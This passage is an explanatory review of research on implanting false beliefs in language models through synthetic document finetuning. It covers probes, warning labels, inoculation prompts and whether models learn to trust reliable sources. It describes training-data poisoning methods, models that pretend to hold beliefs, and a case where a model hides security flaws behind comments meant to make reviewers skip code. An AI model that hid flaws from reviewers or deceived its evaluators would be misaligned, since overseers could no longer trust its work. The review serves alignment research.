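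SDF and the system prompts both did well here on all but the egregious claims. One subtle claim was that a fictional Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices in the ratios of the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the SDF model whether a master's course in finance should include more psychology and neuroscience. The model said it should, and cited Marconi, a brain-scan study and a hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%, none of which the question mentioned. The prompted model gave almost the same answer, while the model edited with AlphaEdit gave a balanced one without the invented research. Some claims also affected answers on more distant topics. For example, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Although the documents were all in English, the models gave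 matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

Part of this success could come from a tendency to mention the claim whenever a related subject comes up. A model that mentions Fibonacci ratios in any discussion of finance would pass the question about the master's course without reasoning from the claim to the curriculum. Slocum and colleagues did find such a tendency. For example, a model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval could bring up Relyvrio when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. The web texts and the masked tag greatly reduced this tendency, but the final models still mentioned their claims somewhat more often than the original model did. The smart oven is better evidence, apart from any citations of the claim, because a program for baking cakes needs a temperature whether or not the model tends to mention one.

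A false claim also spreads unevenly to related beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a LessWrong post, uses probes to measure this spread. For instance, if training documents report that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025, a model should also rate it more likely that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. In the post's experiments, a model with 3 billion weights shifted related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also shifted control beliefs that should not have changed. A model with 8 billion weights shifted the control beliefs less but did not always update the related ones.

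Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their specification, a text that sets out how a model should behave. Models trained on documents about different specifications could then end up with different values after identical fine-tuning.

### Arguing with the model

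Slocum and colleagues challenged both the prompted models and the SDF models by telling each one that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The prompted models then dropped many of their false claims, while the SDF models' answers barely changed.

One of the false claims was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, by 52% to 48%. They actually rejected it. The researchers showed each model a text containing the false result, told it that another model with false beliefs had written the text, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model could still easily recall the true result, and answered that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment. The SDF model did not give the true result. It disputed a minor point, whether a six-week abortion ban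 had taken effect, and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns of conversation. The SDF models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade Claude with supporting details from the invented world. Pointing out conflicts with other facts didn't work well either, since the models tended to reply that the matter required a "nuanced understanding". The models were again less likely to hold their position on the egregious claims.

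The researchers implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently weakened the claims. The model switched between the false claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript about baking cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. This may be because training seldom rewards reasoning models for doubting facts they would normally rely on. Later models could behave differently.

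The SDF models dropped much of the false claim when an authoritative source, a simulated web search, returned the true description. But the original model shifted about as readily toward the false description when the search returned that instead, so the result shows a general sensitivity to supplied text more than a recovery of the truth.

### Could the model be pretending?

A model that plays a part would also give false answers consistently, which is a serious problem for the simpler tests. In a replication of the four measures that Wang and colleagues used, with a false claim about honey, a model instructed to pretend that the claim was true scored 100% on all four. Its scores barely fell when the prompt also warned it that it had learned something false, or supplied the true facts. These scores don't show that the model believed the claim, because the prompt told it to pretend.

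Slocum and colleagues ran a similar check and got a more reassuring result. Their pretending model also scored well on direct questions, but its score dropped sharply when they told it to scrutinise its own reasoning, while the SDF models' scores did not. The two results conflict, perhaps because the claims and prompt wording differed. Telling a model to be honest evidently does not reliably stop it from pretending.

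Their better test uses scenarios in which a false answer would cause real harm, so that pretending to believe the claim conflicts with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave far fewer false answers than the SDF model, which kept giving them as before. This is good evidence that the SDF model was not pretending in those two classes, but it doesn't settle the matter for the egregious claims, where the other tests had already raised doubts.

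### What truth probes detect

The third group of tests applies truth probes to the implanted claims. The simplest kind of probe, which Wang and colleagues used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, subtracts the average internal activity $h$ on false statements from the average on true ones to get a direction $w$:

$$w = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

The probe classes a new statement as true if the model's activity on that statement lies far enough along $w$. Wang and colleagues computed $w$ from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. The probe also classified simple statements about cities and the sizes of numbers with an average accuracy of 95%, so it detects something broader than correct translation. When they applied it to the implanted claims, it classed many of the false statements as true and many of the corresponding true ones as false.

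Slocum and colleagues found the same in Llama 3.3 70B with a slightly different probe, for all but the most egregious claims. They also found it for claims given in system prompts. The probe therefore gives much the same reading for a prompted claim, which the model abandons after one sceptical instruction, as for a claim learned from 40,000 documents. It seems to register whether the model is treating a statement as true at that moment, which is less than most people mean by belief. When the sceptical instruction was added, the readings fell further for the prompted claims than for the SDF claims, in line with what the models wrote.

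A standard probe learns only from ordinary true and false statements, so it can miss what distinguishes a claim implanted by SDF. If the model's activity on a statement consisted of just two numbers, the first might separate ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, while the second was the same for both. The probe would then ignore the second number. SDF might move "cakes bake at 450°F" to the true side on the first number and give it an unusual value on the second. The probe would class the claim as true, even though the second number would distinguish it from ordinary truths.

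An adversarial probe could find that second number because its training examples include implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they had not trained the model on. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Without the implanted true claims, a probe could succeed by flagging everything that came from synthetic documents.

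These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all of the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. For those claims, the method found no single direction that separated the falsehood from genuine knowledge.

It is less clear what the probes were detecting in the claims they caught. The researchers broke one probe's direction down into interpretable features. Some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would expect, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly have been detecting wording typical of the model that wrote them. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be distinguishable from genuine knowledge even if the model does not disbelieve it.

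### One law for calculating and another for criticising

One model calculates with an inverse cube law but rejects the law when asked to criticise it. Wang and colleagues saw the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the false law to solve a physics problem but picked the real one when given descriptions of both.

In an experiment about code, they implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". A system prompt then told the model to hide security flaws in its programs. The model sometimes placed these comments in its code, as if to keep reviewers away from the flaws, even though it almost never chose the false description in the comparison test.

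Wang and colleagues define belief loosely, as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". By that standard the Kansas model qualifies and the gravity model is a borderline case, since the definition doesn't specify how wide the range must be. The gravity model's weights may support both laws, with the request determining which one it uses. A physics problem resembles the synthetic textbooks, while a request to find errors resembles the much larger body of text in which writers correct mistakes about physics. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why the egregious claims are fragile, since pretraining text contradicts them most often.

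### Traces on unrelated text

Ordinary knowledge about cakes has no obvious effect on how a model processes an article about football. Knowledge from SDF can. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the change in activity at each of the first five tokens:

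$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right)$$

When the researchers translated this average into words for a small model trained on the cake documents, the top results included "culinary" and the Korean words for art and science. If training had only added a fact about ovens, the average should have contained little about baking. When the researchers added a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ to the model's activity as it wrote, it produced text like the training documents, even in reply to an unrelated request.

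They then gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models came from SDF and the others from different kinds of narrow training. With the readings and five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the general subject in 91% of cases. Without the readings, it did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the readings got most of the specific details right for only 30% of the models.

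One possible explanation is that every synthetic document in a set concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its training loss by expecting that subject from the first token, before the text gives any sign of it. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the component of the activations along $\bar\delta_j$. The models became worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the component were a form of overfitting. The masked tag probably helps because it marks a document as synthetic, so the model can learn to expect cakes only after the tag.

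These traces reveal the subject of the implanted claim but give little evidence of whether the model treats the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had recently learned something and asked what it was. The models named the implanted subject about equally often whether the question described the new information as true or false.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removes most of the trace. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, one web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced it substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably name the subject. But in one small Llama model, the extra text also weakened the implanted claims. The main tests of belief depth used equal numbers of web texts and synthetic documents, so these traces probably explain little of their results. The run with the adversarial probes left out the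 web texts to save computation. Its 40 subjects made it less narrow than a run on cakes alone, but some of what the probes detected may still have been a trace of this kind.

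## What happens when false documents say that they are false

The synthetic documents in these experiments presented their claims as true. People usually discount a text once they learn it is made up. A capable model might do the same, which would stop SDF from working. Slocum and colleagues tested this by giving models every chance to notice that the documents were false.

They first tested the effect of telling models about the method. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of Wang and colleagues' post about SDF, with references to the tested claims removed, and then on the false documents. They also pasted the post into the system prompt of another set that had already learned the claims. Neither change made the models less likely to state the false claims.

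### Documents that open with a warning

Next, the researchers put a warning at the top of every false document. The short version described the text as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". The long version also summarized the invented story and identified the false parts, which for the cake documents would include the oven temperature and the frozen butter.

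Both warnings lowered belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to the more plausible ones. A more eye-catching warning, which called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", did no better. The researchers also trained models on chats, computing the loss on both the user's message and the assistant's reply, and put a warning at the start of one or the other. The warning in the user's message worked slightly better, but again only on the egregious claims.

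When the researchers asked whether a document with a warning was trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised the content as false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the false documents on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as much so as the ones with a warning. After SDF, models were worse at recognising synthetic documents on their own implanted subject. They rated these documents as more realistic than before, and for the Kansas vote and the Relyvrio approval they rated them as more realistic than a sample of real web text.

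Recognising a false document does not necessarily change what a model learns from it, though, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text. Slocum and colleagues suggest that during training the models either do not use their ability to spot false documents, or use it and absorb the content anyway. The test scores cannot show which is true.

The scores may also not reveal an effect of the warnings on plausible claims. Without warnings, models scored highly on direct questions about these claims after 10,000 documents, a quarter of the usual number. If a warning made each document only a quarter as effective, the score after 40,000 documents might barely fall. Scores on egregious claims still rise with extra documents at that point, so the same weakening would be visible. Repeating the experiment with a few thousand documents would show whether the warnings slow the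 learning of plausible claims too.

### Two ways to fit the same documents

Suppose every baking document opens with the same warning. A model could learn to predict "450" after a warning and keep predicting "350" everywhere else, or it could learn to predict "450" everywhere. Both solutions give the same probabilities to every token in the baking documents, so they have the same loss. They differ only on text without a warning, which includes the test questions.

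Let $p_1$ be the probability of "450" after a warning and $p_0$ its probability without one. The mean loss at the temperature token is

$$L = -\log p_1$$

and $p_0$ does not appear in it. Training changes $p_0$ only as a side effect, because the same weights help to produce both probabilities.

A very small model shows how large this side effect can be. Suppose the choice is only between "450" and "350", and the log-odds of "450" are

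$$s = a + b\,w$$

Here $a$ is a weight that always applies, $b$ is a weight that applies only when a warning is present, and $w$ is the strength of the model's internal signal for the warning, which is zero when there is no warning. The weight $b$ starts at zero. Each training step raises $a$ in proportion to $1-p_1$ and $b$ in proportion to $(1-p_1)w$. Since $b$ is then multiplied by $w$ again, $a$ accounts for $1/(1+w^2)$ of the total change in $s$, and that part of the change remains when the warning is gone.

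The table gives $p_0$ after training has raised $p_1$ to 0.99, for two claims: one that is initially very unlikely under the model and one that is initially fairly plausible.

| Strength of the warning signal in training | $p_0$, starting from 0.01 | $p_0$, starting from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no signal) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

The middle row looks a lot like the experimental result: the warning cuts the implausible claim's probability by about half and barely lowers the plausible claim's. The toy model treats both claims identically, but the implausible one starts out less probable and needs a larger change, so losing half of that change leaves it at even odds. Real networks have far more ways to connect the two situations, and nobody has measured anything like $w$ in these experiments, so the toy model only illustrates what could happen.

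Other training data can determine which of the two solutions the model learns. If some documents had no warning and gave 350°F, a model that expected "450" everywhere would have a high loss on them. Mixing in ordinary web text does not have this effect, because few web pages discuss the temperature for baking a cake. It does penalise a model that mentions cakes in an article about football.

This may be why the masked tag and the web texts reduce stray mentions of the claim but do little to weaken the claim itself. In line with this, stray mentions increased again when Slocum and colleagues kept the tag but removed the web texts.

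*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) directly trains a model to depend on such a marker. Continued pretraining first links a special token to a field of hazardous knowledge, and fine-tuning then makes the model's behaviour depend on whether the token is present.

### An instruction to pretend

One intervention did prevent implantation. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on synthetic chats that supported the false claim, each with a system prompt that gave the full false description, labelled it as false and told the model to "pretend as if these facts are true". They removed the system prompt before testing. The model then answered as if it had never learned the claim, for plausible and egregious claims alike. (In their earlier check for pretending, the instruction was in the prompt during the test, so the model was supposed to give false answers.)

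The chat format alone can't explain this, since chats without the instruction implant claims well and chats with only a warning still implant the plausible ones. The instruction alone isn't enough either. Putting a summary of the false story and an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents fully protected the model only against the egregious claims. It also substantially lowered scores on the test that compares descriptions of the true and false worlds, but some implantation remained.

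The researchers' explanation is that the instruction puts the model into a role-playing state. On this view, the gradient mostly changes the parts of the network that produce the role, and the parts that produce the usual truthful assistant change little. In the toy model, a role would be a signal with a large $w$. A chat may provide a stronger signal than a document such as a news article because a chat includes an assistant that can play the role.

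This remains a hypothesis, because the experiment measured answers after training and did not locate the changes in the network. Another possible explanation, which doesn't involve a role, is that the model can predict "450" in the reply by copying it from the false description in the system prompt. If the prompt already raises $p_1$ to 0.95 before training, there is little loss left to reduce. In the toy model with $w = 1$, raising $p_1$ from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise $p_0$ only from 0.01 to about 0.02.

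The long warning is some evidence against the copying explanation, because it also summarised the false story but did not protect against plausible claims. But the two conditions differ in several ways. A summary contains less to copy than the full description. Document training also normally computes the loss on nearly every token, so if that included the warning, the model would have learned the claim from the summary itself. The informative comparison would be a chat whose system prompt gives the full false description without asking the model to pretend, but Slocum and colleagues do not report one.

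### Prompts that protect against a bad character

Researchers have studied the same idea in more detail for character traits than for facts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trains a model with a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, then tests it without the prompt. Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost completely prevented this wider misbehaviour for three datasets, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

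In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant prompts protected a model much less than relevant ones. If any fixed text could serve as the signal, as in the toy model, both kinds should have protected equally well. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on malicious answers and scored the resulting "evil" behaviour from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without a protective prompt and 31.6 with a set of three prompts that asked for evil behaviour. With neutral instructions it was 95% of the unprotected score, and with random sentences it was 97%.

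The prompts that worked also made the training text easier to predict. Before training, the mean loss on the malicious answers was 3.70 nats. It fell to 3.36 with the evil prompts and rose to 3.83 with neutral ones. This fits the idea that a protective prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so training changes the weights less. It could also explain why an instruction to pretend, which calls for the model to state the claim, works better than a warning, which only comments on it. Measuring the loss on the false documents under each prefix before training would test this with little compute.

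Lower loss may not be the whole explanation. Grant and colleagues also tracked how strongly the training signal pushed the model's internal activity towards an "evil" direction. The evil prompts reduced this push almost to zero, but that reduction does not seem to fully explain the protection. Artificially removing the push from unprotected training hardly reduced the evil behaviour, and removing it from protected training did not weaken the protection. The paper concludes that a complete explanation is still missing. Even a complete explanation of how a model acquires an evil character might not apply to how it acquires a belief about ovens.

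Irrelevant prompts do sometimes matter. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that a fixed, arbitrary prompt in training can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is removed. The trait has become conditional on the prompt, so a test without the prompt misses it. Grant and colleagues found a partial version of this effect when they changed the system prompt between training and testing, and most of the evil behaviour that had remained despite the protective prompts disappeared.

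### Never learned, or learned and hidden

Slocum and colleagues' experiments address, to different degrees, whether a warning that a document is false changes what a model learns from it, and what happens to the false claim if so. A model might process the warning and still learn the same thing, and a changed result does not show what happened to the claim.

| Question | Warnings | Instruction to pretend, in chats |
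|---|---|---|
| Can the model read it? | Yes, when someone asks | Not tested separately |
| Does it change the update? | Yes for egregious claims; little sign of it for plausible ones | Yes |
| Does the learned claim stay tied to it? | No for plausible claims; unknown for egregious ones | Unknown |

The models stated the plausible claims even in tests without warnings, so they clearly had not learned to state them only alongside warnings. When a score falls, the cause is less clear. The model may have learned little about the claim, or it may have learned the claim but state it only in a context like the one in training. The difference matters to anyone who wants to keep a falsehood out of a model, because in the second case a later prompt could still elicit the claim.

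Experiments on behaviour suggest that such a boundary can form, but that behaviour trained inside it tends to appear outside it too. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a "quarantine" token and trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents describing AI systems that behave badly in the quarantine context and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model to give risky medical, financial and sports advice under a system prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without the token.

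The model gave risky advice in 21% of cases. A model fine-tuned with the same system prompts, but without the earlier documents, did so in 49%, so the lower rate came from the meaning the model had learned for the token. The model still learned other things from the fine-tuning data. When the risky advice was in German, for instance, it learned to answer in German. But prompts that resembled the quarantine prompt brought back some of the bad behaviour even without the token. The results also did not replicate reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and an ordinary prompt asking for harmful advice during training protected at least as well.

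The leak can have little to do with what a prompt means. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which statements similar in form to the training prompt triggered misaligned behaviour even when they meant the opposite. A model that learned a false claim under an instruction to pretend might therefore repeat it when instructed *not* to pretend.

An obvious test is to restore the instruction after training and see whether the model states the claim again, but Slocum and colleagues don't report doing this. Reusing the original system prompt would show little, because it contains the false description and the original model could answer from it. A better prompt would ask the model to play the same role without naming the claim, and the questions would cover details that appeared in the training chats but not in the description. If the trained model supplied those details and the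 original model did not, then the claim was in the weights even when the instruction was absent.

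## Can a model learn to discount unreliable text?

The warnings in these experiments labeled the documents false, but no other training text depended on whether the documents were false. People usually come to distrust a source because its claims keep turning out to be wrong. A model might learn distrust the same way if its training data contained a source's claims along with other text that confirmed or contradicted them.

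If a model learned to discount unreliable text, that would be implicit meta-learning, in which ordinary training changes how much a model later absorbs from different kinds of text. "Meta-learning" means learning how to learn, and researchers usually design special algorithms for it. It is "implicit" when it results from next-token training alone. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration.

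### Two tags with different records

The team fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights and no instruction tuning, on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a random alias and trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases. Separate training texts, called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that meant nothing to the model beforehand.

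In the first stage, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. In the second stage, the model was trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers about them.

| Stage | Definition | Question and answer in training |
|---|---|---|
| First | *reliable tag* xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| First | *unreliable tag* abc Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
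| Second | *reliable tag* bgn Darwin | None |
| Second | *unreliable tag* qwe Curie | None |

A definition never appeared in the same text as its questions, so the model could not copy the name from its context. Each tag covered 1,000 people in the first stage and 320 in the second. The researchers asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it matched the definition, regardless of the tag. A model that says qwe was a scientist has absorbed the definition despite its tag.

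The model absorbed more of the new definitions that had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with fresh aliases and tags. It was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

The second stage included no questions to answer, so its loss did not favor absorbing definitions with one tag over those with the other. The model's training losses on the two kinds were practically identical. The difference must therefore come from how the first stage changed the weights.

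Even in the first stage, the model did not completely ignore definitions with the unreliable tag. It answered new questions about an alias slightly worse after training on a false definition than with no definition.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how reliable the tags were. When half of each tag's definitions were true, the model treated the two tags alike, and it distinguished between them more as their reliability diverged. When 95% of one tag's definitions were true and 95% of the other's were false, the model absorbed the first tag's few false definitions more than the second tag's few true ones, even though the training answers contradicted those false definitions and supported the true ones. Apparently, a model can absorb a source's occasional errors more readily when the source is usually right.

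One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen, and it answered direct questions about names better for these than for definitions with the reliable tag. If the first stage had taught it to trust one tag and distrust the other, its performance with the unfamiliar tag should have fallen between the two. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did give better results when they trained on the data from both stages at once. The two-stage experiment therefore shows a difference between the two familiar tags, but not that a model absorbs more from a source with a good record than from an unknown one.

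### Model size, word order and batch size

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with size. This may be partly because larger models know more. A model can detect a conflict between the definition and the answer only if it knows that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also appeared in larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. The paper's main text reports a replication in T5-3B, which has a different architecture, but the detailed results are much less clear.

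The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on a task in which aliases stood for numbers. They found a weak but statistically clear effect, so the effect does not require pretraining on ordinary text. It also appeared in an image-recognition network.

The effect generally appeared only when the name came last, as in "xyz Cleopatra". If the name came before the alias, the model usually learned little from the definition under either tag. This is an instance of the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A source's track record can't make much difference if the model can't recall the statement when asked about it.

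The effect also weakened as the batch size (the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights) increased, and it practically disappeared when every update used the whole dataset. But large batches also made the model worse at answering questions in general, so this result is hard to interpret.

### Why the tags might affect learning

One proposed explanation concerns the gradients. Suppose that a training step on a definition has gradient $g_d$, and that $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on a related question. For a small step, the loss on the question changes by about

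$$L_q(\theta - \eta g_d) - L_q(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns to predict the definition but gets no better at answering the question. The loss on the definition can fall equally fast in both cases.

According to the gradient-alignment hypothesis, the first stage moves the model to weights at which the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag align with those of their questions. This has some theoretical support, since training in small batches tends to favour weights at which the gradients of different examples agree, though less so as batches grow. For the unreliable tag, alignment would make the answers in the training data harder to predict, so training is less likely to produce it.

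Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the hypothesis by measuring gradients for the second-stage people before the model had trained on them. The gradients of definitions and questions were more similar in direction under the reliable tag. But the squared distance between them, which is closer to the quantity in the theory, was not smaller, probably because the gradients under the reliable tag were also larger. The direction result is almost a restatement of the original finding, since by the formula above, a definition helps with the question when their gradients align. The cause of the alignment is still unclear.

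The selective-retrieval hypothesis is that the difference arises when the model answers. On this view, the model stores definitions with different tags in somewhat different places in its weights, and during the first stage it learns to draw on the place that holds the reliable ones. New definitions are then stored in the same places as earlier ones with the same tag, so the model treats them the same way.

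If the model looked up an alias's tag in this way, a probe of its internal activity while answering should be able to detect which tag the definition had. The researchers trained such a probe, but with the standard word order it did no better than guessing. It did work when the alias came before the tag, so the failure was not due to the probing method itself. A probe also could not tell which aliases had a definition at all. This is arguably evidence against another possible explanation, that the model retrieves information only from the "reliable" place and gets random noise for every other alias.

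Both hypotheses could be true, since the first concerns why training produces the effect and the second how the weights represent it.

A more intuitive reading is that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a similar account: the model infers a source's reliability because it would explain the answers in the training data. This describes the result well, but it doesn't explain why the model would apply the inference to new definitions during training when the loss doesn't reward it.

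Ordinary words don't necessarily work better than learned tags. In another test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the two tags. The model absorbed the "is" definitions more than the "is not" definitions when tested on questions about a person's name, but not on questions about the person's attributes, such as the country they lived in.

### When sources contradict each other

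The effect can look much stronger when two sources disagree. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment on GPT-3 with 60 fictional chatbots. In the training data, two sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

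The model gave the TechNews version for 98% of the remaining chatbots when the additional descriptions always agreed with TechNews, 92% when they agreed with it 75% of the time, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable.

These numbers are not directly comparable with the small effect in Pythia. In these tests, the model had learned two competing answers, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every case. It also only had to recall a description. Early attempts to make the model behave in the way the more reliable source described were inconclusive.

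A pretrained model already has some preferences of this kind. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote ten biographies of each, five in one style and five in another, with facts that conflicted between the styles. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on all the biographies, they measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the facts from the first style, with 50% meaning no preference.

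| First style | Second style | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The results behind these averages varied a lot by type of fact. The model favoured newspaper style over novel style 80.1% of the time for birth dates but only 55% for employers. This preference was just as strong when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so the model was not simply favouring the style that resembled the test. The preference for newspapers over social media was also stronger in larger Pythia models.

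Li and colleagues suggest that a model prefers a style because texts in that style have tended to agree with the rest of its training data. They tested this with biographies that each began by naming an invented newspaper. Two groups of newspapers gave conflicting versions of each person's biography. For some people, the researchers added neutral biographies and varied how often these agreed with each group. For the others, the model saw only the two conflicting versions. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between the versions for these other people. As the support became more one-sided, it increasingly favoured the version from the better-supported group.

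The same thing happened when the only clue was whether a publication's volume number was above or below 1,000, so the model can learn cues more abstract than a name. Moving the newspaper's name to the end of the biography seemed to prevent the model from learning the distinction, as its internal activity no longer separated the two groups. Next-token prediction would lead us to expect this, because a name at the end can't affect the model's predictions of the facts before it.

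The researchers then applied the method to real styles. Equal support for newspapers and novels erased the original preference for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. The reversal helps to rule out an explanation based on word order, which mattered so much in the experiments with tags. The styles might differ in word order too, but a fixed difference in wording would not make the preference change direction.

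None of these facts was true, since the people did not exist. The effect depended on how a statement related to the rest of the training text, as with the predictable errors in Krestnikov's experiments. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories might gain credibility in this way. Li and colleagues used only synthetic biographies and did not test the explanation in pretraining.

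### What a source tag does in pretraining

Tagging useful text can also help a model memorise more of it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies. An eighth of the training tokens came from "useful" biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The junk reduced the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of about 20, but only by a factor of two when every useful biography began with a special token.

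The useful biographies helped because their facts recurred, so storing them reduced the loss. They were no truer than the junk. By this standard, 40,000 documents falsely recommending 450°F for baking cakes would also be extremely useful. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting domain names such as wikipedia.org in front of pretraining documents so that a model can learn which sites are rich in knowledge. The model could also learn to favor a site that repeats the same false claims.

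Later experiments on web text confirm that such labels can make pretraining more efficient, but they disagree about which ones work:

- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that short topic labels helped about as much as web addresses.
- *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a benefit only from web addresses, which allowed a model to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training with 60 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic or format did not help.
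- *Beyond URLs* (2025) found the same saving with detailed quality scores, but none with coarse labels.

A label's detail seems to matter more than any judgement of quality, perhaps because a precise label groups similar documents together. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also do harm, because models trained with them were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt. All these results concern general performance, so they don't show that a model absorbs fewer falsehoods from sites with a poor record.

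### Credible names on false documents

Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in SDF. They had Claude revise their false documents in four ways. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, and another replaced them with believable fictional ones. A third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. The fourth replaced technical terms with lay language.

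The first three versions implanted the claims about equally well. Lay language lowered belief on some measures, especially the test in which a model compares descriptions of the true and false worlds. This agrees with the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found, but the evidence is weak because the descriptions in that test are highly technical and may have been less familiar to a model trained on lay language. Rewriting the documents in lay language also changed far more of the text than changing a name does, and often made them more generic.

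Other features of the documents mattered more. Slocum and colleagues started with poor drafts, some of which still contained placeholders for names, and had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the invented story, or having them support it more directly, strengthened the implanted claims substantially. Making them more realistic helped much less.

These results do not necessarily conflict with implicit meta-learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues first trained their model on data in which the tag indicated whether a definition would help predict other text. The institutions in the SDF documents had only whatever reputation the model had learned in pretraining, and nothing in the fine-tuning data made that reputation useful for prediction.

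Models probably have some ability to tell which sources are credible. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that they clearly favour more credible sources when a prompt contains conflicting information, but in *The SMeL Test* (2025) no model consistently relied on the right source. As with the warnings, this ability may not affect what models learn from a document.

The SDF test could also easily have missed a small effect, such as a 60 to 40 preference like those in the style experiments. All the documents in a set supported the same claim, so the test never set a less credible source against a more credible one. As with the warnings, there were probably also so many documents that a small loss of effectiveness on plausible claims would not have been visible.

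A better test would combine the two designs. One fictional publisher could recommend baking cakes at 450°F and another at 350°F, in equal numbers of realistic documents. The training data would also include both publishers' claims on other subjects, along with independent text that usually supported one publisher. The researchers would then ask the model for the baking temperature without naming either publisher, and repeat the experiment with independent text that usually supported the other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list realistic training data as an important next step.

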